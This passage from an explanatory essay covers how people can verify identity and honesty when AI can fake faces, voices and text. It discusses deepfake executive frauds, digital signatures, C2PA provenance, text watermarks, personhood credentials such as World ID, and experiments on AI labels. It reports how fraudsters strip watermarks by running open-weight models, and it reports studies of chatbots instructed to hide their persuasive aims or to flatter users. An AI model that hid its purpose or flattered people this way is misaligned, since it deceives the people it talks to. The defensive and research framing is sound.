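A family code word also helps confirm who is calling, and it works from a borrowed phone. Carol and Daniel agree on an odd phrase in person, and anyone who asks for money in an emergency has to give it. The check fails if they forget the phrase or choose something guessable, such as the dog's name. A fraudster could also call Daniel, pretend to be Carol and ask him for the phrase. Asking about a shared memory is a looser version of the same check. It works like the diagnostic questions in the lie-detection experiments, as long as the answer isn't on social media.

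In a December 2024 public notice about criminals' use of generative AI, the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase. It told people who get a suspicious call to hang up, look up the organisation's number and call it themselves.

Neither method is evidence of honesty, since the real Daniel might want the $900 for something other than rent.

### Checking on a stranger

Carol can't use a call-back or a code word to identify Vivian, because those checks connect messages to someone the recipient already knows, and Carol didn't know Vivian before the messages began.

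A mutual acquaintance could provide a check that Vivian does not control. If Carol's dentist has known Vivian for ten years, that is evidence that Vivian is who she says she is. It is also some evidence that she is honest, because she has a reputation to protect. This evidence is much weaker if Vivian suggested the dentist, or if the dentist has also met her only online. The dentist could also have been deceived by the same platform and recommend it in good faith.

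Meeting in person would show whether Vivian is human and looks like her photographs, but not whether her name is real or she means well. Confidence tricksters worked face to face long before phones existed. Even if the wrong person turns up, he may have a convincing explanation. Rosenthal-Stott and colleagues recall a British case in which a 33-year-old convicted sex offender befriended a 17-year-old girl on Facebook by posing as a teenage boy. When they met, he claimed to be the boy's father, and he murdered her. A first meeting with a stranger should therefore be in a public place, and someone else should know about it.

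Carol could also check the investment itself. Financial regulators in many countries publish registers of authorised firms, and if the uncle's platform isn't on the register, she has a strong reason not to invest her $500. Finding the name there is weaker evidence, because fraudsters often use the names of genuine firms. She would need to contact the firm using the details in the register and ask whether the app belongs to it.

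### What a video call can still show

A video call used to be a convenient substitute for meeting, because Carol could compare the caller's face with the photographs and watch it react to what she said. Software can now copy a face and a voice during a live call, so she may see the face she expected while talking to somebody else.

US prosecutors allege that three people used such copies in a fraud that took about $129 million from companies around the world. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), they often began by emailing a company's accounting department, posing as the chief executive and asking for help with a confidential deal. They followed up with a phone or video call, using AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes image. The supposed executive then told the employee to contact a lawyer, whom the group also impersonated,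 for instructions on where to send the money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) reports arrests in Spain and the United Kingdom. Extradition requests are pending, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the indictment, explains that the lawyers' names were real. An employee who searched for the name would probably have found a genuine lawyer at a genuine firm, but the search could not show whether that lawyer was the person on the phone. The group also had a handwritten script for employees who wanted to ask a colleague. The caller would reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody else had signed the confidentiality agreement yet.

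A fraud at Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo group, also relied on a false lawyer. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that a WhatsApp message that seemed to be from Intesa's chief executive arrived in February 2026, and that an AI copy of a well-known business lawyer's voice backed it up. Fideuram's chairman believed the message and told the finance department to arrange transfers, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). About €95 million went abroad, and in September €36 million was still missing.

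In both cases the lawyer seemed to independently confirm what the executive had said. A second person telling the same story strengthens the evidence only if a liar would have trouble supplying that person. Here the fraudsters supplied both people, so the lawyer's confirmation added almost no evidence, though it probably made the victim much more confident.

An employee at a New York investment bank authorised one of the alleged transfers, a payment of about $2.85 million. Brinsa notes that the bank's back office stopped it, though the indictment doesn't explain why. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same routine. Brinsa suggests hanging up and calling the chief executive on a number the company already has. Someone who wasn't on the call should then confirm the receiving account, using information that the callers didn't supply.

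The advice to call a known number should stay useful longer than advice about spotting fakes, because such a call does not depend on how good the imitation is. In its 2024 notice, the FBI also told people to look for distorted hands, unrealistic eyes and unnatural movements, but these flaws become rarer as the software improves.

A video call with Vivian would give Carol decent evidence that someone is present, weaker evidence that the face is real, and very little evidence of anything else. Many insiders from scam compounds described faked faces in short video calls. Even if the face is real, the woman on the screen may not be the person who writes the messages.

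### How a digital signature works

Daniel has to reveal the family code word to prove that he knows it, and anyone who overhears it can use it next time. A digital signature lets him prove that he holds a secret without revealing it.

1. Daniel's phone generates two matching numbers, a private key that never leaves the phone and a public key that he gives to everyone. Calculating the private key from the public one would take impossibly long.
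2. When he writes a message, the phone computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter.
3. The phone combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature, and sends it along with the message.
4. Carol's phone computes the fingerprint of the message it received, then uses Daniel's public key to check that the signature matches.

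A version with small numbers shows how the two keys fit together. It uses RSA, one of the oldest signature methods. Suppose Daniel's public key is the pair 3,233 and 17, his private key is 2,753, and the message's fingerprint is 2,790. To sign, his phone raises 2,790 to the power of 2,753, divides by 3,233 and keeps the remainder:

signature = 2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65

To verify, Carol's phone raises 65 to the power of 17 and again keeps the remainder:

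65^17 mod 3233 = 2790

The result equals the fingerprint, so the signature is valid. If a fraudster changes $900 to $9,000, the fingerprint changes, and 65 is no longer a valid signature. He would need the private key to produce a new one. With numbers this small, he could work out the private key by factoring 3,233 into 61 × 53, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor with an ordinary computer.

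A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact message, but not who that person was. A thief with Daniel's unlocked phone can sign as Daniel. Carol also needs to be sure that the public key is his, either because he gave it to her in person or because an organisation she trusts has signed a certificate that connects the key to his name.

Signal and WhatsApp offer a related check, in which two people meet and compare a code that the app derives from their keys. If the keys later change, the app can warn them. But the keys also change when someone buys a new phone, so a genuine correspondent who did so would set off the same warning as an impostor.

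The check shows even less when the correspondent is a stranger. Vivian can create a key pair in a second and sign every message with it. Carol would then know that the same key had signed the question about the anaesthetic and the request for $500, but two workers at a compound could be sharing that key.

Cryptographic checks are reliable only if the underlying mathematics holds. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that a newly discovered threat to some cryptography now in use led the US National Security Agency in December 2026 to urge operators of the most sensitive American networks to replace that cryptography faster, though British officials saw no immediate danger.

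### Signed records for pictures and sound

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a message or file came from and how it was changed. For pictures, video and sound, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021.

Under the standard, a camera or program attaches a record called a manifest to each file. The manifest contains a fingerprint of the picture and can include the device or software that made the file, the time, any edits and whether an AI system generated the content. The camera or program signs the manifest with a private key. The certificate usually names the company behind the device or software, such as Leica or Adobe, rather than the person who used it.

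If Daniel crops a signed photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second signed manifest that refers to the first, and a viewer can follow the changes. If he alters it in a program that doesn't support the standard, the fingerprint no longer matches the photograph and the check fails.

The manifest is easy to lose because it is metadata, information stored alongside the image, and many websites and messaging apps discard metadata when they compress a file. A screenshot creates a new picture with no manifest. Without a manifest, the check can't be run, and the recipient can't tell a stripped photograph from one that never had a manifest. Some companies also hide a watermark in the image, or store the image's fingerprint in a database, so that software can recover a lost manifest.

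The more genuine photographs carry a valid camera record, the more a missing record should worry Carol. Suppose 5 percent of the genuine photographs that reach her carry one, and 1 percent of scammers' pictures do. The likelihood ratio of a missing record is then 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, which is practically no evidence. If 95 percent of genuine photographs carried one, the ratio would be 0.05/0.99, and a missing record would cut the odds that a picture is genuine to about a twentieth of what they were. These figures are invented, but they show why a scammer loses little by stripping the record as long as most honest people send pictures without one.

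A valid record can mislead too. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a screen or a staged scene. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign an image it had not taken. If Vivian sends Carol a signed picture of a sunset, Carol can learn something about the camera from the signature, but not who owned it.

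### Why words are harder

A camera's maker can vouch for how a picture came about because the camera records light from the scene, but a keyboard records only which keys somebody pressed. Even if Vivian's phone certified that she had typed every word by hand, she could have copied them from a chatbot on another screen. A digital signature on a text message shows which cryptographic key signed it, not who composed the words or whether they are true. Anyone can also copy the words and paste them elsewhere without any record that was attached to them.

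The New York bank employee's email shows how a valid signature can mislead. Brinsa reports that it came through an electronic signature service with a confidentiality agreement attached. Such a service can sign its emails to prove that they come from its own servers, but that signature would not show whether the customer who requested the email was the chief executive.

Signed text is most useful when the recipient already holds the right key and requires a signature that matches it. If Fideuram had accepted payment orders from Intesa's chief executive only with a signature that matched a key it already had, a copied voice would not have been enough. Carol has no such key for Vivian. Proof of personhood, a separate proposal, could at least connect an account to a real person.

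### Watermarks in text

A watermark is meant to show that a program composed the words. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before choosing each word, then picks green words more often. Readers don't notice, but a detector that has the rule can count the green words.

If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person should use about 100 green words in a 200-word message and would almost never use 140 by chance. In a 20-word message, the same share is 14 green words, and a person would use at least that many by chance about six times in a hundred. Vivian's messages are mostly short, so a detector would have to combine many of them. The detector would also do worse if someone had reworded or translated the messages, as workers in scam compounds often do.

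Anyone can avoid the watermark by choosing a different model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so a fraudster can run the model on his own computer. He then controls the software that picks the words and adds the watermark, and he can leave the watermark out. Researchers have tried building the watermark into the parameters themselves, but further training can weaken or remove it.

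A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text. Finding a watermark wouldn't prove fraud either, because many honest people use a chatbot to word their messages.

### How far adoption has come

By 2026, Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon all had some cameras that could sign pictures using the C2PA standard. Google's Pixel 10 phones, on sale since 2025, sign photographs by default. OpenAI, Google and Adobe attach C2PA records to images that their AI systems generate. LinkedIn and TikTok read some of these records and show users a label, though people may not interpret the labels correctly. Since 2024, Google has also added its SynthID watermark to the text of its Gemini chatbot's answers.

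A picture's provenance record is most vulnerable between the camera and the viewer, where a single app that discards metadata can remove it. From January 2027, a California law will require large online platforms to show users the provenance data that files carry, and a year later it will extend to new cameras and phones. In 2026, the European Union began requiring companies that offer generative AI to mark its output, including text, so that software can recognise it. These rules should make records more common among honest senders, which would make a missing record more informative for pictures. They will help less in a conversation like Carol's, which consists mostly of short plain texts from someone who does not intend to comply.

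## How can someone prove that there is a person behind an account?

Vivian can create as many cryptographic keys as she likes, so a valid signature from one of them is no evidence that she is a person. A key would be better evidence if each person could have only one, and if somebody had met that person before approving the key. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system of this kind. A personhood credential is a digital credential that lets people prove that they are real and distinct persons. Tobin South, who worked on the proposal, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that people could use one to prove they are human without revealing anything else about their identity.

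The proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace where the person uses it, even if the issuer and every website pool their records. According to Adler and colleagues, AI systems cannot pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits.

### Daniel joins a dating site

Suppose Carol's son Daniel wants to join a dating site that allows one account per person. He first enrols with an issuer, which could be a government office, a charity or a company. He brings his passport, and a clerk compares his face with the photograph and checks that nobody has enrolled with that passport before. Daniel's phone then generates a private key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys. The issuer has to record that someone has used the passport, but it doesn't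 have to record which key went with it.

Daniel now has to prove to the dating site that he is on the list. If he sent an ordinary signature, the site would see which public key it matched, and any other site he joined would see the same key. His phone therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is "I hold a private key that matches one of the public keys on this list."

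A locked door can illustrate how this is possible. It stands halfway round a corridor that loops from a single entrance, and any member's key opens it. While the doorkeeper looks away, Daniel goes in and turns left or right. The doorkeeper then calls out which side he should come back from. If Daniel has a key, he can always obey, going through the door when he needs to. Without one, he can obey only if he happened to pick that side, so he fails half the time. Someone without a key would have about a one in a million chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. After 20 successes, the doorkeeper is convinced that Daniel has a key, without having seen it or learned which member's key it is. Software replaces the door with a mathematical problem, and Adler and colleagues note that many such methods are efficient enough for practical use.

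Daniel could still repeat the proof and open ten accounts. To prevent this, his phone also combines his private key with the name of the site to compute a pseudonym, which cryptographers call a nullifier. One way of doing this works like the RSA example, with small numbers in place of the real ones. Suppose Daniel's private key is 7, and the software has turned the dating site's name into the number 2 and a political forum's name into 12. The phone raises the site's number to the power of the private key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder:

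dating site: 2^7 mod 23 = 13

political forum: 12^7 mod 23 = 16

Daniel is always number 13 on the dating site and number 16 on the forum. If the dating site bans him for harassment and he signs up again with a new name and photograph, he will still be 13, so the site can turn him away. With numbers hundreds of digits long, neither site could work out his private key or tell that 13 and 16 are the same man. The phone must also prove, again in zero knowledge, that it computed the pseudonym from a key on the issuer's list, because otherwise Daniel could invent a new number whenever he wanted.

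The site has learned that somebody who enrolled with this issuer wants an account and doesn't already have one, but not Daniel's name. The issuer hasn't learned that he is dating. Neither of them has checked what he writes in his profile, so he could still falsely claim to be a surgeon.

If Daniel loses his phone and the issuer kept no record of which key was his, the issuer can't tell which key to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire quickly so that a lost or stolen one soon becomes useless. But an issuer that replaces credentials too readily will give some people several.

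### Making sure that nobody enrols twice

This mathematics applies only after a key is on the list. Whether the list contains one key per person depends on how the issuer checked people before adding their keys, and each way of checking has a different weakness.

| Method | What prevents a second enrolment | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Government documents | The issuer records that someone has used this passport or tax number | Dual citizens have two passports, and about 850 million people have no official identification |
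| Iris, face or fingerprint | The issuer compares each new scan with the earlier ones | The scanner has to be trustworthy, and nobody can replace a leaked iris |
| Vouching | Existing members confirm that they know the person, and software examines who is connected to whom | Someone with separate circles of friends may get a credential through each |
| Simultaneous events | Nobody can attend two at once | Everyone has to turn up at a fixed time, often repeatedly |

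A credential based on a document is good evidence of a distinct person only if it is hard for one person to get several such documents, so a passport is much better for this than a library card. It also matters whether someone checks the document in person, since software can now produce a convincing selfie of someone holding a driving licence. Some passports avoid this problem because they contain a chip with government-signed data that a phone can read and check.

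Almost everyone can use biometric scans, because nearly all people have irises or fingerprints. Vouching needs neither documents nor scanners. Carol's dentist could confirm that Vivian exists, but would not know whether Vivian's tennis club had already vouched for her under another name. Adler and colleagues therefore think vouching is better for showing that a person is real than for showing that she hasn't already been verified.

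At a simultaneous event, people gather at the same moment in many places, and the organisers give each person one token. Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019, moved the event online. Every one to three weeks, all its members logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles by recognising the order in which photographs told a story. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, estimate from anecdotes that a quick solver could sometimes manage two accounts and very rarely three. Programs failed to create fake accounts during the period the paper covers, which ended in May 2022. Models have since improved so much that they may now be able to solve such puzzles, in which case the two-minute limit would no longer restrict how many accounts one person can run.

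Newer proposals combine the methods. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of credential. A trusted authority issues the first, which certifies that the holder is unique and can include basic facts such as age. People issue the second to each other to record their reputations and real-world dealings. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes the same pair, with companies, universities or communities issuing the first kind. Each issuer confirms that the holder is unique within its own community, so a student with a job could have two such credentials.

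Choudhuri and colleagues define precisely what such a system should guarantee and give efficient constructions that meet the definitions. The system should resist duplicate identities, prove that the holder is a person, and prevent different sites from telling that they are dealing with the same holder. Following a standard technique in cryptography, they describe an imaginary go-between who does the whole job with perfect honesty and discretion, then build a protocol that achieves the same without the go-between. This strengthens the mathematical half of the proposal, but no theorem can establish that the clerk looked at Daniel's face or that the dentist has ever met Vivian.

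### World ID

The largest system in use belongs to World, formerly Worldcoin, whose founders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. To get its full credential, a person looks into an Orb, a device that photographs their irises and converts the images into a code. The system then checks that nobody has already enrolled with a matching code.

World claimed in April 2026 to have verified nearly 18 million people across 160 countries, according to SecurityBrief US. It has grown quickly from the 6 million sign-ups that Adler and colleagues report for July 2024, but 18 million is still only about one person in 450 worldwide. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes World as relying on partnerships to drive adoption.

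World listed several of them in its announcement that month. Tinder users in selected markets, including Japan and the United States, can visit an Orb once, link their accounts and get a "verified human" badge. For a limited time, they also get five free "boosts", which push their profiles to the top locally. Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* (2026) says the badge is optional and calls the rollout global, though World's wording is narrower. DocuSign is working with World on a way for people to prove they are human when they sign documents. In October, World launched tools for banks. According to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026), these tools combine a check that a live person is present with cryptographic credentials.

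The Zoom integration goes further than a badge by comparing three images: the signed image from the person's visit to the Orb, a selfie taken on their own device during the check, and the video that others on the call can see. A match is evidence that the face on the screen belongs to the person who enrolled, so the check would have hindered the fraudsters who copied chief executives' faces. However, it does not analyse the sound.

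EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) explains that World's app handles three types of proof, and that only the strongest, Proof of Human, requires a visit to an Orb. Axios notes that each company chooses the level it wants, so two accounts "verified with World ID" may have passed different checks. World also expects that determined attackers may fool an Orb, according to its white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote.

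Regulators have objected mainly to the collection of iris data. Kenya suspended sign-ups in August 2023, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had gathered there. Spain's data protection agency halted scanning in March 2024 after complaints, some of them about the scanning of minors. Bavaria's regulator, which supervises the company for the European Union, ordered it in December 2024 to provide a proper way of deleting data, and World appealed. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator stopped World from paying people for scans because it said money could undermine their free consent. World now has several parties compare its iris codes jointly, so none of them needs to hold a complete code. This reduces the damage from a leak but doesn't address Brazil's objection to payment.

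Someone who enrols for the payment may also be happy to let a stranger use the credential for a little more money, whereas someone who enrols to date or to bank has a use for it and would miss it.

### Renting a real person

Idena members earned tokens for each ceremony they passed and for helping to run the network, and they had to keep passing ceremonies to keep their accounts. To discourage people from buying accounts, the designers made the network lock up a fifth of everything an account earned. A seller who still had the key could withdraw that money after the sale, which would destroy the account.

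So they rented accounts instead. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe "puppeteers" who obtained other people's private keys and controlled their accounts. The most successful puppeteers paid the owners to return for each ceremony and prove again that they were human. An account earned as little as $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every one to three weeks, but that was enough to make the arrangement worthwhile. By May 2022, 23 people or groups controlled at least 40 percent of the accounts and received nearly half of the rewards. The three biggest controlled about 19 percent of the accounts. Nearly every account belonged to a real person, but a large share of those people weren't running their accounts. Ohlhaver's coauthors Nikulin and Berman both hold Idena tokens, and Nikulin founded Idena, so they had little to gain from reporting this.

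Adler and colleagues foresaw this problem. If services set no limits, they expect "authentication farms", where people verify themselves and hand the account to a program, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve puzzles meant to keep bots out. They recommend limiting credentials to one per person per issuer, which makes them scarce and gives people more to lose by handing them over. They also recommend expiry dates or regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. But Idena had the problem despite strict limits and very frequent checks. Regular checks are a good defence against a thief, who can't produce the victim's face or fingers, but they do much less against someone renting the account, who can ask the owner to come back for each check.

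The 40 percent is not a forecast for dating sites. Idena paid people for having accounts, which gave puppeteers a reason to collect them, and in some of the hidden groups that pooled accounts, the members were cooperating rather than working for a puppeteer. A dating site doesn't pay its users, and anyone banned for fraud can no longer date there, which is a stronger deterrent for people who wanted to.

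A scam compound may not need to pay outsiders for credentials, because its own workers can get genuine ones. Traffickers often confiscate workers' passports, and they could take the workers to an issuer or order them to have their irises scanned. The division in Myanmar that insiders described had about 300 staff, so it could open about 300 accounts on a site that accepts one issuer and 900 on a site that accepts three.

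Proponents can reply that 900 is far fewer than a million. Adler and colleagues accept that someone could hand a verified dating profile to an AI and use it to deceive people, but they argue that one profile will do less harm than many running in parallel. This is the best argument for the credential. Suppose a fraudster rents a verified account for $14, the top of the range an Idena account earned in a round, and spends 4 cents per target on a week of automated replies. The fraudster again stands to gain Vivian's $500.

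| What the site allows | Rent per target | Total cost per target | Payers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited accounts without credentials | $0 | $0.04 | 1 in 12,500 |
| One account per credential, which reaches 200 people before the site closes it | $0.07 | $0.11 | 1 in about 4,500 |
| One account per credential, which may write to five people | $2.80 | $2.84 | 1 in about 175 |

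When people had to write the replies, a fraudster broke even if one target in 25 paid. Proof of personhood alone restores very little of that protection, because a program can use one rented account to write to hundreds of people. Most of the protection comes from the cap on new conversations. The site needs the credential to enforce the cap, since otherwise the fraudster could open a new account for every five people. However, a cap of five would annoy many honest daters.

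So a credential could restore some of the difficulty of faking that once made a long correspondence good evidence, but it can't replace what the replies showed. Suppose Vivian had met Carol on a dating site and Vivian's account had a badge. The badge would be evidence that a human being enrolled, but it would look the same if nobody had opened the account for a month. Vivian's question about the anaesthetic is still far better evidence that someone is there. The badge is no evidence of identity, because its designers took great care to keep the name out of it. Nor is it evidence of honesty or of knowing anything about cryptocurrency, since any swindler can get one by passing a face check.

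In the invented example, a week of replies once had a likelihood ratio of 12. For a badge to match that, genuine users would have to be twelve times as likely as fraudsters to have one. This might be true while few people look for badges, but once daters insist on them, fraudsters will want them more than anyone else does.

Credentials should work better against schemes that rely on appearing to be many people. Carol might find 400 glowing reviews of the uncle's trading platform. One person with a program can now post them all, but if the review site allowed one review per credential, the scammers would need 400 people to write reviews or lend their credentials. The same goes for the ten "friends" who vouch for Vivian on social media. But nobody would have asked for a credential in Carol's own exchange, because Vivian started it with a text message to a phone number.

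### When an agent writes for its owner

Even when an account's owner is honest, they may not have written the messages it sends. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot can send email and buy things through whatever accounts its owner connects. If Daniel's Dot emails Carol to thank her for a birthday present, the email comes from his real address, and he may have approved of the sentiment in general without knowing that the agent sent it. Carol would know that the account was Daniel's but would wrongly assume that he had remembered to thank her.

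Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could carry proof that a credential holder stands behind it. A marketplace could then admit agents without learning their owners' names. If an agent cheated, the marketplace could suspend its owner, who could not then send another. It could also detect that five apparently separate bidders in an auction worked for the same person. But a buyer who lost money could not sue an owner nobody can identify, and Adler and colleagues expect some uses to need a fuller system that names the person responsible.

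Companies have started to build parts of this. World has a tool with the software company Vercel that lets developers add a step to an agent's work where a human must verify, and it records each verification. Okta, which sells login software, is planning a product called Human Principal that would let websites check whether a human is behind an agent and limit how much traffic each human's agents create. SecurityBrief US notes that the details are at an early stage and that nobody has promised a delivery date.

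However, proof that someone approved a message doesn't show that they read it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical person who lets an assistant manage a diary, then hands over more and more decisions, and finally becomes a "passive approver" of the assistant's plans. Daniel could approve messages to twenty matches without reading any of them, and each would carry valid proof that a human had been involved. If his matches did the same, two programs could conduct a courtship with valid proof of human involvement on both sides.

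Delegated proof helps most with people who admit that they are using an agent. A fraudster would rather use an ordinary credential to present his program as a person. Adler and colleagues concede that a dating site which bans agents from "verified person" accounts would struggle to enforce the rule, since the owner can hand the account to an agent after signing up. They suggest looking for signs of automation, such as activity at all hours. But Spokoyny and colleagues had already programmed their decoys to wait before answering, and it would be no harder to program an agent to stay inactive at night.

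### Exclusion, surveillance and power

Even a credential that worked perfectly would leave some people out. Refugees may have no documents, older people may find the process confusing, and people who change citizenship or residence may lose a credential that depended on it. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can use different methods, so someone without a passport could enrol another way, and that services can make the credential optional, requiring it only for extra features. They add that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions, and that some of them might find a personhood credential easier to get.

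The promise to keep it optional is hard to reconcile with another part of Adler and colleagues' argument. They expect the owners of honest agents to volunteer proof, which will make agents without it look suspicious. They cite a result from economics that when people can easily show they have a good quality, those who don't show it seem to lack it. By the same reasoning, once most genuine daters have a badge, a refugee without one will look like a scammer, even if the site makes badges optional. Adler and colleagues do recognise a version of this danger, warning that readers may discount what unverified people write.

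Privacy campaigners worry about surveillance, and the cryptography partly answers their objection. A properly built system would not let the issuer or the sites track Daniel, even if they worked together. But sites can still recognise his browser, as many do now, and a dishonest site could ask him to "renew" his credential by uploading his passport. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. People also have to believe they are anonymous before they will speak freely, and few can check a zero-knowledge proof.

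The proponents' strongest reply is that if websites can't tell people from programs, they may demand passports from everyone, which would connect people's legal names with everything they do online. A credential that hides the name is clearly better than that. But it only helps if sites accept it instead of a passport, and a company that makes money from knowing who its users are has little reason to do so unless the law requires it. Adler and colleagues therefore want governments to decide which services should have to accept the credential as a substitute.

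Power is the hardest of the three problems, because the remedy weakens the credential. A single issuer could shut a person out of much of the internet, so Adler and colleagues want several. But each issuer that a site accepts lets a person open another account. They think a handful of accounts per person is tolerable. They are probably right for fraud, where three accounts are much less useful than ten thousand, but it would be less tolerable in an online vote. Bans also become more serious when people can't come back under a new name, which helps keep harassers out but also shuts out anyone the site banned by mistake.

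Some reporting on this subject treats OpenAI's interest as a conflict in itself. Three OpenAI employees helped write the 2024 proposal, and Altman, who runs the company, co-founded World. Adler and colleagues disclose the connection and say they don't endorse World ID or any other system.

An issuer could also cheat by adding ten thousand keys that belong to nobody to its list and selling them. Because the system hides which key is whose, websites would mistake them for the keys of ten thousand ordinary people. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits. An auditor could compare the number of keys with the number of passports in the issuer's records, but would then have to check whether the people in those records had ever come to the desk.

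## Do people read labels and badges correctly?

A badge on Vivian's dating profile would help Carol only if she noticed it and took it as proof that a person had enrolled and nothing more. Similarly, a label that identifies a sender as an AI protects Carol only if it changes what she believes or does.

Researchers have tested AI labels more than badges. In most of these experiments, a label hardly changed how much an argument persuaded people, but it made sympathetic messages less comforting. When only some pictures are labelled, people tend to find the unlabelled ones slightly more authentic. Europe and California now require many chatbots to identify themselves as AI, though fraudsters have little reason to comply.

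### Labels on an argument

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had generated the message, others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

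The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under two points either way. The label is therefore unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. About 95 percent of the people who saw the label believed it, so they had not overlooked it.

The researchers chose policies that few people hold firm views on. Both labels also included the word "expert", which may have offset some distrust of AI. Older people were an exception, responding less well to the AI label than to the human one.

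Some earlier studies seemed to find a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made a text seem less accurate but had little other effect. Apparently, people can rate a text lower because of its author and still move towards its conclusion.

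### Labels in a live conversation

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults each talk to a campaign's chatbot about one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). One group saw no label. A second saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third group's card also listed the chatbot's goal of changing their opinion, the position it would argue for and the text of its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

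| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 percent of each group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30 percent of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

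Carol thinks Vivian is a woman, so she would learn a great deal from a label. Experiments that mislead some participants about their partner are closer to her situation, and two of them had conflicting results. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, some people were told they were debating an "expert" and others knew it was an AI. Of the first group, 45 percent later described their partner in words that clearly implied a person, and 21 percent suspected an AI. The AI weakened conspiracy beliefs about equally in both groups.

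Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar design with 554 British and American adults recruited for their negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. The two debate groups argued with Claude Sonnet 4 about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points if they knew their partner was an AI, and by about 13 if they thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine, but people found the supposed human more neutral.

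To keep up the deception, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes. They later excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, apparently about a third of the human-label group. If the doubters were also harder to persuade, removing them from only one group would have exaggerated the difference. The three invented partners may also have sounded unusually impartial. But if the finding holds, a program has more influence when it hides what it is than when it is honestly labelled, at least when the subject is someone's health.

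### Warnings about what the program is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's longer card halved the chatbot's effect, and people who saw it argued back more in their heads. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so they didn't leave sooner. The card disclosed the chatbot's purpose, its method and its instruction to conceal all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these made people more wary.

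Other recent work also suggests that a correspondent's motive matters more than its identity. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a model is less persuasive when people think it takes sides. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning given before the conversation and, in one study, added information about the particular model's motives.

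Warnings seem to do less against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat them as being in the right. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, lowered trust in it by up to 0.18 standard deviations, a small amount. But people remained about as sure that they had been right, were no more inclined to apologise or make amends, and felt just as understood and cared for.

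The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. The persuasion card named the exact opinion the chatbot would push, so people knew what to resist, while the flattery banner only described a general tendency. People may also find it easier to resist a campaign's view of taxes than kind words about their own behaviour. Vivian's messages to Carol contain both an investment pitch and a good deal of kindness, and a warning might work better against the pitch.

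### Labels on sympathy

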